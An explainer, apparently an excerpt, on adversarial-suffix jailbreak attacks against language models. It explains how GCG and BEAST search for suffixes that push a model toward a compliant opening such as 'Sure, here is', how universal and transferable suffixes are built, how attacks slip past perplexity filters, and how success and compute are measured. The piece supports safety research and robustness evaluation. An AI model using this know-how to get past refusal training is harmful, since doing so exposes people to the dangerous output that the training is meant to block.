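# Fast adversarial attacks on language models: how they work and what they cost

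## Adversarial suffixes and how the cost of finding one is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model trained only to continue text will often provide dangerous instructions when asked for them, so developers further train chat models to decline such requests, which is called refusal training.

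An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. It is usually short, and it often looks like gibberish because a program finds it by search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published the first search that reliably found such suffixes. It took roughly an hour of graphics-processor (GPU) time per prompt. Seven months later Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, cut the time to about a minute on some small open models. Their method, BEAST, doesn't use gradients, the derivatives that Zou and colleagues' search uses to pick promising changes to the suffix. Other fast attacks do use gradients, in a trimmed-down search, so "fast" describes an attack's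 speed rather than its technique.

Whether one search is faster than another depends on how success is defined and how resource use is measured, and research groups do both differently.

### Why the first words of a reply matter

Refusals tend to start the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then tested the base models, the versions before refusal training, and forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a forced opening, but to only 2.1% when its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The phrase made a model with no refusal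 training look nearly safe, presumably because in ordinary writing an apology like that is followed by more refusal.

Qi and colleagues wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves and let models trained to refuse harmful requests continue from there. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also compared each trained model's token probabilities with those of its base version and found that the two differed mostly at the start of the reply.

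*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers three reasons why training mainly changes the start of a reply. People who write example refusals put the refusal first. The training procedure penalises drift from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens. And because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a change at the start affects everything after it. Qi and colleagues add that nobody naturally writes examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns back, so the model gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful start.

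Their measurements come from small models of the Llama-2 generation. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a different kind of safety training, treats the pattern as known in current models, though it cites Qi and colleagues as support. Even older models do not always comply after an affirmative opening. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that attacks on Gemma-7b could quickly make such an opening very likely, but that the model would often refuse immediately afterward. They saw this only when the model also had a safety-minded system prompt, the operator's standing instructions placed before the user's text.

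### The attack loss

If a compliant opening often leads to a compliant answer, the search can aim at the opening alone. Zou and colleagues fix a target string, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and look for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply with it. The quantity to push down is the attack loss:

ℒ(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, s, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

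Here s is the suffix, and x is everything else in the model's input: the system prompt, the user's request and the formatting that marks whose turn it is. The target string y has H tokens, y₁ to y_H. Each p(· | ·) is the probability the model assigns to one token, given all the text before it. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes lower values better for the attacker.

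If a model gives each token in a ten-token target a probability of 0.5, the whole target has a probability of about one in a thousand and the loss is 6.9. Raising each token's probability to 0.9 raises the target's probability to about 35% and lowers the loss to 1.05. Sadasivan and colleagues minimise the target's perplexity, exp(ℒ/H), instead of ℒ. For a fixed target, both measures rank suffixes in the same order.

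Zou and colleagues give two reasons for using this target instead of a complete harmful answer. A full answer commits the search to one wording when the model might be more likely to produce many others. It also ties the suffix to a single request, whereas they wanted suffixes that work on many. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless. Restating the request in the target keeps the reply on topic.

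The loss is therefore a proxy for the attacker's goal, and the Gemma-7b result is a case where it fails to track that goal. It is still convenient because a program can compute it from a single pass through the model, without generating or reading a reply. Computing the loss for one possible suffix is called a candidate evaluation, and these evaluations account for most of the computing in these searches.

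### What the attacker can see

Computing the loss requires the model's probabilities, which not every attacker has. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model, and can compute both probabilities and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies.

Some attacks are gradient-free but not black-box. BEAST, for instance, computes no gradients, but it draws candidate tokens from the target model's next-token probabilities and scores them with the loss, so it can't work through a chat window that returns only text. A black-box attack has to get its feedback from the target's replies. In PAIR, for example, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on those replies.

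### Deciding whether an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which an attack works. The scoring method that takes the least computation is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and count the reply as a success if it contains none. Sadasivan and colleagues scored BEAST this way. They sampled five replies to each attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one reply contained no refusal phrases.

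Counting an attack as successful if any one of five replies is harmful can give a much higher success rate than averaging over the replies. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) distinguishes the average judge score over several replies from the highest. If a prompt draws a harmful reply one time in five, its average is 20%, but the chance that at least one of five independent replies is harmful is 67%. Both numbers are correct, and an attacker who can ask again may care more about the second. However, one paper's average is not comparable with another paper's maximum.

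Phrase lists also make mistakes, since a reply can avoid every listed phrase and still be useless. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges on 100 hand-labelled cases. One judge, which is named after Zou and colleagues' attack and is apparently their phrase rule, counted 23% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. But when Sadasivan and colleagues paid people to review 50 attacked prompts and Vicuna-7B's replies, the raters judged the model broken 96% of the time, compared with 98% for phrase matching. Vicuna has weak safety training, and a model like that usually answers the request if it doesn't refuse.

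Most recent work uses another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and checked six such judges against the labels. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests, counted 4% of the failures as successes and missed 18% of the real successes. A prompt from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, had a false alarm rate of 3% but missed 42% of the successes. Their own prompt for the same underlying model had a false alarm rate of 10% and missed 6%. If an attack truly succeeded on 30% of prompts, judges with these error rates would report about 27%, 20% and 35%, respectively. The distortion is proportionally larger for weak attacks. At a true success rate of 3%, the last judge would report about 12.5%, and roughly three-quarters of those reported successes would be false alarms.

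*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges do little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies. Sampling probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 92% accuracy that Boreiko and colleagues measured for the HarmBench judge. One automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 human-labelled replies in the newer study as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left the confusing cases. Those cases matter because a search that tries thousands of variations and stops at the first flagged reply will tend to stop on one of them. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. A lenient judge makes an attack look faster as well as more successful, because the search ends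 at the first false alarm.

Human raters are the reference point, but they also need a definition of a successful attack. Boreiko and colleagues required a reply to be both harmful and relevant to the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the content was wrong.

Together, these differences can greatly change the success rate reported for the same method. Sadasivan and colleagues reported that BEAST broke Vicuna-13B on 82% of prompts within a minute. Boreiko and colleagues removed the time limit, allowed more computation, and got 32%. They also changed the test requests, added a system prompt emphasizing safety, and replaced the phrase list with a judge model, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the judge model.

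### Counting the cost

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reading or writing L tokens, a common estimate is

forward pass ≈ 2NL FLOPs

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass is what it takes to get probabilities out of the model. Getting gradients needs a backward pass as well, at about twice the cost of the forward one. Boreiko and colleagues use this estimate, and so do Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, who argue for reporting attacks by the computing they consume.

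For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs, and a backward pass takes 2.8 × 10^12. If a GPU does 10^14 useful FLOPs per second, one GPU-minute is 6 × 10^15 FLOPs, enough for about 4,300 candidate evaluations on this model.

That is small compared with the size of the search. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. Trying every single-token replacement in one such suffix takes 640,000 evaluations, or about two and a half hours at this rate, and a search needs many such steps.

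Actual hardware speed can differ greatly from the assumed speed. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that their gradient attacks took 3 to 10 GPU-hours on an Nvidia L40S, depending on the size of the model, for 200 requests at up to ten steps each. Ten hours over at most 2,000 steps is at least 18 seconds a step. The conversion predicts about two seconds for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it should be treated as a rough estimate.

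An advantage of counting FLOPs is that the total doesn't depend on the GPU, the software or how many candidates run in parallel. Other measures can rank the same attacks differently.

Counting queries treats every step as equal. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' accounting, one step of the gradient search takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes, while one step of a template attack, which wraps the request in a ready-made framing, takes one generated reply plus the judge's reading of it. On one model with 8 billion parameters, PAIR had a higher success rate than the templates after ten steps (75% against 67%), but the templates needed only about half as much compute to reach 50%. These totals depend on whether the judge is counted. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads around 2,000 tokens each time, which takes about nine times as much compute as a 250-token reply from a 7-billion-parameter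 target. Leaving it out would greatly reduce the compute counted for attacks that already use little, but would hardly change the figure for the gradient search.

Wall-clock time depends on how much of an attack can run in parallel. A processor can score a hundred candidate suffixes at once but has to generate a reply one token at a time, so an attack that uses few FLOPs may still take a long time. The attack also has to fit in the card's memory. BEAST fits on a 24-gigabyte card, where it takes slightly over its one-minute limit, but Sadasivan and colleagues used a 48-gigabyte card to fit the methods they compared it with. Boreiko and colleagues dropped the one-minute limit from their comparison because a time limit isn't comparable with the other attacks' stopping rules.

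An attack that calls a commercial model also incurs fees, which are not captured by measuring computation on the attacker's own processor. Sadasivan and colleagues paid $10.25 to run AutoDAN, a rival method that relied on GPT-4, on 50 prompts with two minutes for each, or about 20 cents a prompt.

Boreiko and colleagues point out that counting FLOPs also has a loophole, since an attacker who copies a working prompt from a list uses zero FLOPs. Several published attacks start from templates or suffixes prepared earlier, and the count leaves out the work of preparing them.

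## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: the slow method that others speed up

Zou and colleagues named their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and it is still the standard point of comparison. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, used 33 published methods as baselines, about half of them modifications of GCG. A full run of GCG takes an hour, nearly all of it spent on one part of the algorithm.

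### One step of the search

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. Testing every replacement at every position would take hours per step, so GCG uses a gradient to choose promising replacements, tests a small sample of them, and keeps the best one.

Computing a gradient requires continuous inputs. A model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic also works on vectors with fractional entries, such as 0.9 in one and 0.1 in another, even though no text corresponds to them. The attack loss therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry, and one forward and one backward pass compute these derivatives for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

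Write gᵢ(v) for the derivative at position i with respect to the entry for token v. Replacing the current token a with token b moves a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

Δℒ ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

At a given position gᵢ(a) is the same for every replacement, so ranking the tokens by gᵢ(b) is enough. One step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current suffix.
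2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. Build B candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix, picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on each candidate to get its exact attack loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to the first step.

"Coordinate" means that the algorithm changes one position at a time, and "greedy" means that it takes the best candidate at each step without considering later steps. The published version takes that candidate even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's.

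Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens, k = 256 and B = 512, and ran the search for 500 steps. With these settings, the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps (20 × 256), and each step evaluates about a tenth of them, or about 26 per position.

Most of these parts are older than GCG. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the one-hot gradient to pick character swaps that fool text classifiers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact check of a shortlist, one position at a time. GCG's main change is to spread the candidates over all positions in every step.

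### Why the gradient can only shortlist

A derivative describes how the loss responds to a very small change, but swapping a token is a large change because the model's input jumps from one token's vector to another's. Suppose the loss along the straight line between two tokens is 4 − 3t + 4t², where t = 0 is the current token and t = 1 is the replacement. The slope at the start is −3, so the linear estimate of the loss after the swap is 1. The actual loss is 5, which is higher than the original 4. The loss is lowest at t = 3/8, but that point is a mixture of the two tokens' vectors and can't be entered as text.

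The ranking has another weakness. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and GCG estimates the change from a swap as the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. This product can be large because the swap points in a good direction or merely because the embeddings are far apart. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG can therefore rank a long jump in a poor direction above a shorter one in a good direction. The linear estimate is presumably also least reliable for long jumps.

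In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well the gradient's ranking predicts which token swaps help. They used GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to find text that strongly activates a chosen direction in the model's internal representations, rather than to overcome refusals. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones helped. A token near the top of that list was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked part contained more of the helpful tokens. The gradient therefore carries some information, but far too little to justify simply taking the top-ranked swap.

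GCG uses the exact loss to make its final choice among candidates, so it can work with a poor gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient and leaves the rest of the search unchanged.

### A toy example

In an example with invented numbers, the vocabulary has five words (cup, red, soon, tall, seven) and the three-word suffix "cup red soon" has an attack loss of 6.0. Each position has four possible replacements, which makes 12 swaps. With k = 2, the search uses the gradient to shortlist two replacements per position, or six swaps. With B = 4, it evaluates four of those six.

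| Position | Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup → tall | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | cup → seven | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | red → cup | 4.9 | not evaluated |
| 2 | red → soon | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | soon → tall | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | soon → red | 5.0 | not evaluated |

A search that relied on the gradient alone would put "tall" in the first position and raise the loss to 6.8. GCG picks "red → soon", which had the weakest estimate of the six, and the loss falls to 4.4. Even if "soon → red" would have lowered the loss to 4.1, GCG could not have picked it because that swap was not in the batch.

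The next step starts from "cup soon soon" with a new gradient. The swap "cup → seven" lowered the loss by 0.8 in the previous step, but a token's effect depends on its neighbours, and with "soon" in the middle the same swap might raise the loss to 4.7. This is why GCG doesn't apply every swap that helped.

The random batch and the greedy choice both make the result depend on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation in ordinary text. They concluded that the search easily gets stuck at a point where no single available swap helps much.

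### Where the hour goes

With 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, a full run makes 256,000 candidate evaluations. For the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 100-token input, that comes to about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOPs. At 10^14 FLOPs per second, the time divides up like this:

| Part of a step | FLOPs per step | Time per step | Time for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (one forward and one backward pass) | 4.2 × 10^12 | 0.04 seconds | 21 seconds |
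| Exact losses (512 forward passes) | 7.2 × 10^14 | 7.2 seconds | 60 minutes |

The gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the computation, so computing it faster barely helps at these settings. Even removing the backward pass would save only 0.4%. Choosing the 512 swaps with the gradient's help gives a better sample than choosing them at random and takes almost no extra compute.

Plain GCG can complete only about eight steps in a one-minute attack on one GPU. Each step changes at most one token, so if the suffix began as 20 exclamation marks, at least 12 of them would still be there at the end.

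The estimate of an hour depends on the assumptions. A system prompt of 300 tokens would quadruple the compute for each evaluation, unless the attacker stores and reuses the computation for that part of the input. A smaller batch reduces the compute for each step. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues' figure of 131 forward passes per step is consistent with a batch of 128, plus three for the gradient.

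An attacker can also stop GCG early. In Zou and colleagues' runs, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly for the remaining steps, so a search that checks for success along the way may need only a fraction of the 500 steps. If a new method stops at its first success but GCG has to complete all 500 steps, part of the reported speed-up over GCG comes from the stopping rule.

### What the hour bought

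Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two tasks, with 100 examples of each. The first was to make the model output an exact harmful string, on average 16 tokens long. The second was to make it reasonably attempt a harmful request. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and 99% of the requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had much more safety training, the rates were 57% and 56%.

With the same number of evaluations per step as GCG, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. It differs from GCG only in choosing one position before it selects candidates, so a step is largely wasted if that position has no good replacement. Yet on the requests, AutoPrompt reached 95% on Vicuna, almost level with GCG. Vicuna is so easy to attack that a high success rate on it is weak evidence of a good search, and several fast attacks have their best reported results on that model.

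Zou and colleagues also ran PEZ and GBDA, two methods that search over continuous vectors. Neither produced a single exact string on either model, but the comparison was uneven. Each method worked on 16 suffixes at once for 500 steps, which is less than a tenth of GCG's compute if a step takes one forward and one backward pass per suffix.

Later tests of GCG have given mixed results. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) attacked five small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 requests from Zou and colleagues' collection, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The standard attack succeeded on 94% of requests for Mistral-7B, 91% for Vicuna-7B, 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, 40% for Llama-2-7B and 11% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

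Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, reported a success rate of only 9% on Llama-2 with the usual 20 tokens, 500 steps and shortlists of 256. They used a different set of requests and list a learning rate, which GCG does not have. Their version may therefore differ from the published one, so the 9% deserves less weight than the other figures.

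Failed runs use as much GPU time as successful ones, or more if the search stops when it succeeds. At one GPU-hour per run, a 56% success rate means an average of 1.8 GPU-hours for each working suffix, and an 11% rate means about nine.

### Models trained to resist cost more

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three 7-billion-parameter models never to write the word "purple", then used GCG to find suffixes that made the models begin their replies with it. Each suffix took an average of 12 hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU.

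The 12-hour average covers models with and without the extra training, but resistant models probably account for most of it, because the researchers produced 30 suffixes for each model trained to avoid the word. Each search also had to find a suffix that worked on ten questions at once, which takes longer than attacking a single prompt. The average therefore doesn't directly measure how much time resistance adds to the hour estimated above.

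The search settings show the effect of training more clearly. Before the training, a 20-token suffix and 100 steps were enough for an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama model. Afterwards, the search needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps. The researchers then trained the model further on prompts that already carried adversarial suffixes, and the next successful search used 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. If the rest of the input is 80 tokens long, each evaluation in that search takes 3.8 times as much compute as it did originally, and there are 23 times as many steps. With the same batch size, the whole search takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

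The increase was uneven. Attacking Vicuna took 1,000 steps after the first round of training, but after the second round, one search succeeded in 500 with a suffix of the same length.

### Four ways to save

Leaving out the gradient, the compute that GCG spends per prompt is roughly

T × B × 2NL / m

where T is the number of steps, B the number of candidates per step, 2NL the cost of one forward pass, and m the number of prompts on which the finished suffix works. For the standard attack on a single prompt, m is 1. Faster methods reduce one or more of these factors.

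An attacker can reduce the compute per evaluation, 2NL, by screening candidates with a smaller model before running the target model on them, or by not reprocessing the unchanged part of the input for every candidate.

Choosing better swaps wastes fewer evaluations, so the search can use a lower T or B. The ADAPT measurements suggest that swap selection could improve a lot. Many GCG variants change the ranking or the sampling, while BEAST drops the gradient and takes its candidates from the model's next-token probabilities.

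Giving up the discrete search removes B. If the suffix is a set of continuous vectors, ordinary gradient descent can update all the positions at once, and a step takes as much compute as three forward passes instead of 515. The same compute therefore allows about 170 times as many steps. The difficulty is turning the vectors back into tokens without losing what the optimisation gained. PEZ and GBDA failed to produce even one exact string, which suggests how hard that can be.

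Reusing a suffix raises m. The search takes more compute because it scores each candidate on several prompts, but a search that takes 25 times as much compute can still be worthwhile if the suffix works on 1,000 requests. Zou and colleagues built such suffixes from the start, and some also worked on closed models that the search had not used.

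## BEAST: a search without gradients that takes about a minute

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) builds its suffix one token at a time, drawing candidates for each token from the target model's own predictions, whereas GCG starts with a complete suffix and repeatedly replaces its tokens. Beam search is an old way of generating text that extends several partial texts side by side and, after each added token, keeps only the few that score best. The score is normally the text's probability, but Sadasivan and colleagues replaced it with the attack loss, in its perplexity form.

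### Growing the suffix

BEAST has two main settings. One, k₁, is the number of partial suffixes that the search keeps, and the other, k₂, is the number of next tokens that it tries for each of them. The search runs as follows:

1. Give the model the user's request and sample k₁ different next tokens. Each is a one-token suffix.
2. For each partial suffix, compute the model's probabilities for the next token and sample k₂ different tokens from them. This makes k₁ × k₂ candidates, each one token longer than before.
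3. Add the formatting that closes the user's turn to each candidate, and compute the perplexity of the target string.
4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the lowest perplexity and go back to step 2, until the suffixes have L tokens.

The program also stores the best candidate found so far, of any length, and returns it at the end. In the experiments, k₁ and k₂ share a single value, k, and L is 40 for the attacks on refusal training.

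In step 2 the user's turn is still open, so the model predicts what the user would type next. In step 3 the turn is closed, so the model's probabilities are for its reply. The suffix is therefore built from plausible user text, and the search favours suffixes that make the target reply likely.

Suppose, in an invented example, that k = 2 and the two partial suffixes are "in five" and "as a". The search samples "steps" and "words" as next words for the first, and "list" and "short" for the second. If the target's perplexity is 7.1 with "in five steps", 8.4 with "in five words", 6.2 with "as a list" and 6.9 with "as a short", the search keeps the last two because their perplexity is lowest. It drops every suffix that begins with "in five", even if one would have turned out better three tokens later. A larger k makes such losses rarer, but the search needs k² evaluations per token, so the computation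 grows quickly.

### Counting the work

The first token needs no scoring, and each of the other 39 needs k² candidate evaluations, so the total is 39 × k², or 351 at k = 3 and 8,775 at k = 15. A full run of GCG makes 256,000 evaluations, about 29 times the larger total, and 8,775 would cover only 17 of its steps. BEAST is faster because it evaluates far fewer candidates. Dropping the gradient saves almost nothing directly, since the gradient was less than 1% of GCG's computation.

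Step 2 also needs a forward pass for each partial suffix, plus one for the very first token. Sadasivan and colleagues timed the attack on Vicuna-7B with one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card:

| k | Candidate evaluations | Passes to propose tokens | Reported time | Passes per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 351 | 118 | 10 seconds | 47 | 66% |
| 15 | 8,775 | 586 | 2.65 minutes | 59 | 98% |

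The running times roughly match the number of passes. The larger search does 20 times as many passes and takes 16 times as long. Some gap is expected because a GPU works more efficiently on 225 candidates at once than on nine. Both speeds are also close to the 71 passes per second implied by the earlier assumptions of 10^14 FLOPs per second and a 100-token input.

The same count shows that the headline one-minute attack stops before the search is complete. For models with 7 billion parameters, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) used k = 15, which needs 2.65 minutes to reach 40 tokens. *BEAST*, the code they published with the paper, has a time limit that cuts the search short. At the average speed in the table, a minute covers about 15 of the 39 steps, so the one-minute suffixes were probably less than half the full length. On Vicuna-13B, where each pass takes nearly twice the compute,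 k = 15 would allow only about eight steps in a minute. They reduced k to 9 for that model, which allows about 21.

### The one-minute comparison

The main experiment used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Each attack had one or two minutes per request on the A6000. Sadasivan and colleagues judged success by the phrase rule described earlier, applied to the best of five replies.

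Two of the rival methods share the name AutoDAN but are unrelated. AutoDAN-1 evolves prompts from hand-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN-2 is a gradient search that also rewards readable text. The table gives success rates after one and two minutes.

| Model | No attack | BEAST | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-2 | AutoDAN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% → 96% | 58% → 92% | 46% → 56% | 20% → 32% | 10% → 24% |
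| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% → 93% | 26% → 58% | 44% → 64% | 22% → 26% | 16% → 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% → 87% | 72% → 82% | 60% → 62% | 68% → 80% | 54% → 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% → 12% | 1% → 7% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 0% |

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia. These three models answered at least 93% of the requests without a suffix, so success rates near 100% on them are not evidence that the attack works.

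On Vicuna-7B, BEAST's lead is large after one minute and nearly gone after two. The first version of the paper, released by Sadasivan and colleagues in February 2024, gave PAIR's 46% as the best rival result in one minute. GCG's 58% appeared only in the later conference version. That result is surprisingly high, since GCG completes only about eight steps in a minute by the earlier estimate. Apparently a few good swaps are enough for Vicuna-7B. BEAST's lead lasts longer on Vicuna-13B, where it is still 29 points ahead of the best rival after two minutes.

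The paper's abstract compares BEAST's 89% success rate in a minute with that of a "gradient-based baseline" that takes over an hour to reach 70%. That baseline is AutoDAN-2, which took 66 minutes per prompt. The claim that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster matches 66 minutes divided by 2.65 minutes and by 1 minute. Comparing two methods that produce readable suffixes is fair, but the ratio doesn't measure BEAST's speed-up over GCG.

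The ranking also depends heavily on the time limit. With no limit, AutoDAN-1 succeeded on every Vicuna-7B prompt in an average of 2.87 minutes, while BEAST succeeded on 98% in an average of 2.65 minutes. Within two minutes, AutoDAN-1 had succeeded on 24%. Unlike BEAST, AutoDAN-1 needs hand-written starting prompts and paid calls to GPT-4. PAIR gained little from extra time because the researchers limited it to five rounds in three parallel conversations, which took about a minute.

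On Llama-2-7B, the only one of these models with thorough safety training, BEAST succeeded on 9 of the 100 requests. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it worked on almost every request for fake news, so its successes seem to reflect a weak spot in the model's training more than a general ability to break the model.

All the open models in this experiment date from 2023. The stricter retest by Boreiko and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on slightly newer models. BEAST succeeded on 2% of requests for Llama-3-8B, 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10% for Gemma-2-2B and 14% for two small Llama-3.2 models. It averaged 10% across all ten models, compared with 28% for GCG.

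*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports success rates for BEAST of 0% on Llama-2-7B, 12% on Vicuna-7B and 93% on an early Qwen model, using HarmBench requests and a judge that requires a harmful, relevant answer. The fall on Vicuna-7B, from 89% to 12%, is too large for phrase matching alone to explain, since people who read the replies in the original study thought nearly all the attacks had worked. Harder requests probably explain some of the fall, and scoring that doesn't accept the best of five replies may also contribute.

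### What readable text costs the search

BEAST's suffixes usually look like a rambling, badly edited continuation of the request, whereas GCG's look like random symbols. BEAST's are more readable because step 2 samples tokens in proportion to the model's own predictions; the loss has no readability term.

With k = 15, BEAST tries only 15 of the roughly 32,000 possible tokens after each partial suffix. It will almost never try a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the model, however much that token would lower the loss. GCG can put such a token in any position. It can also change an early token once the later ones are in place, while BEAST never revises a token it has kept.

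How much this restriction matters presumably depends on the model being attacked. An easily broken model has plenty of working suffixes that look like ordinary text, so a search limited to such text wastes few evaluations. These suffixes may be rare for a model that is hard to break, and searching longer then helps little. Doubling the time on Llama-2-7B, for example, added only three points. The restriction should hurt most when the target string is unnatural, such as a sequence of random tokens.

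The setting k controls this trade-off. A larger k₂ lets the search consider less likely tokens, which raises the success rate but makes the text less natural, and the larger batches take longer. Restricting the search to likelier tokens gives the attacker some protection against defences that look for improbable text. A filter that rejected any prompt more improbable than the most improbable plain request in AdvBench reduced BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%.

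Sadasivan and colleagues also tested a variant that selects only every nth token by its effect on the target and takes the others directly from the model's predictions. A suffix then has 40n tokens, of which 40 are selected this way. As n went from 1 to 5, the average time rose from 2.58 to 5.57 minutes because the inputs got longer. The success rate varied between 84% and 100% with no trend, and the attack worked about as well at n = 5, where the search selected only a fifth of the suffix, as it did at n = 1.

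### One suffix for several requests or models

To find a suffix that works on several requests, BEAST needs one list of suggested tokens for all of them. For each partial suffix, it adds up the model's raw next-token scores over all the requests, turns the sums into a probability distribution and samples k₂ tokens from it. It then ranks the candidates by their total loss over the requests.

Sadasivan and colleagues made two suffixes for each of two models, using ten AdvBench requests per suffix, and tried them on 80 other requests. On Vicuna-7B, the suffixes worked on 95% of the requests used in the search and 84% of the new ones. On Vicuna-13B, the rates were 80% and 68%. With a smaller beam (k = 10 instead of 15), success on new requests fell to 79% on Vicuna-7B and 48% on Vicuna-13B.

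This attack scores as many candidates as the ordinary one, but each takes ten forward passes instead of one. With 40 tokens and k = 15, that comes to 87,750 passes, or about 25 minutes at the speed in the earlier table. Such a suffix works on about 77 requests, so the search averages about 20 seconds per request, and the average keeps falling as the attacker reuses the suffix.

A similar sum lets the search attack two models at once. Sadasivan and colleagues added the losses of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B for each of 25 requests, then sent the resulting prompts to models not used in the search. The prompts succeeded 88% of the time on Mistral-7B, 40% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 12% on GPT-4-Turbo. The Mistral figure overstates the attack's effect because that model answered 43% of the plain requests in the main experiment. The GPT-4-Turbo figure amounts to three requests out of 25, and the one example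 in the paper is a weak success. The suffix contained a request for irrelevant basketball statistics in place of the real content, and the model agreed to write them. The scoring rule counts the reply because it contains no refusal phrase.

BEAST can also supply training data for defending a model. Sadasivan and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B with 100 HarmBench requests, duplicated the resulting prompts to make 500 training examples, each with a refusal as the answer, and trained the model on them for one pass. A new BEAST attack on the retrained model succeeded only 15% of the time, and the model still answered 98% of clean prompts.

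### Using the same search to cause errors and detect training data

BEAST can optimise any score computed from the model's probabilities. In one experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues used it to make answers worse. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and searched for suffixes that made the model's sampled reply as improbable as possible, without specifying what the reply should say. The idea is that a model pushed into improbable text will also make more mistakes.

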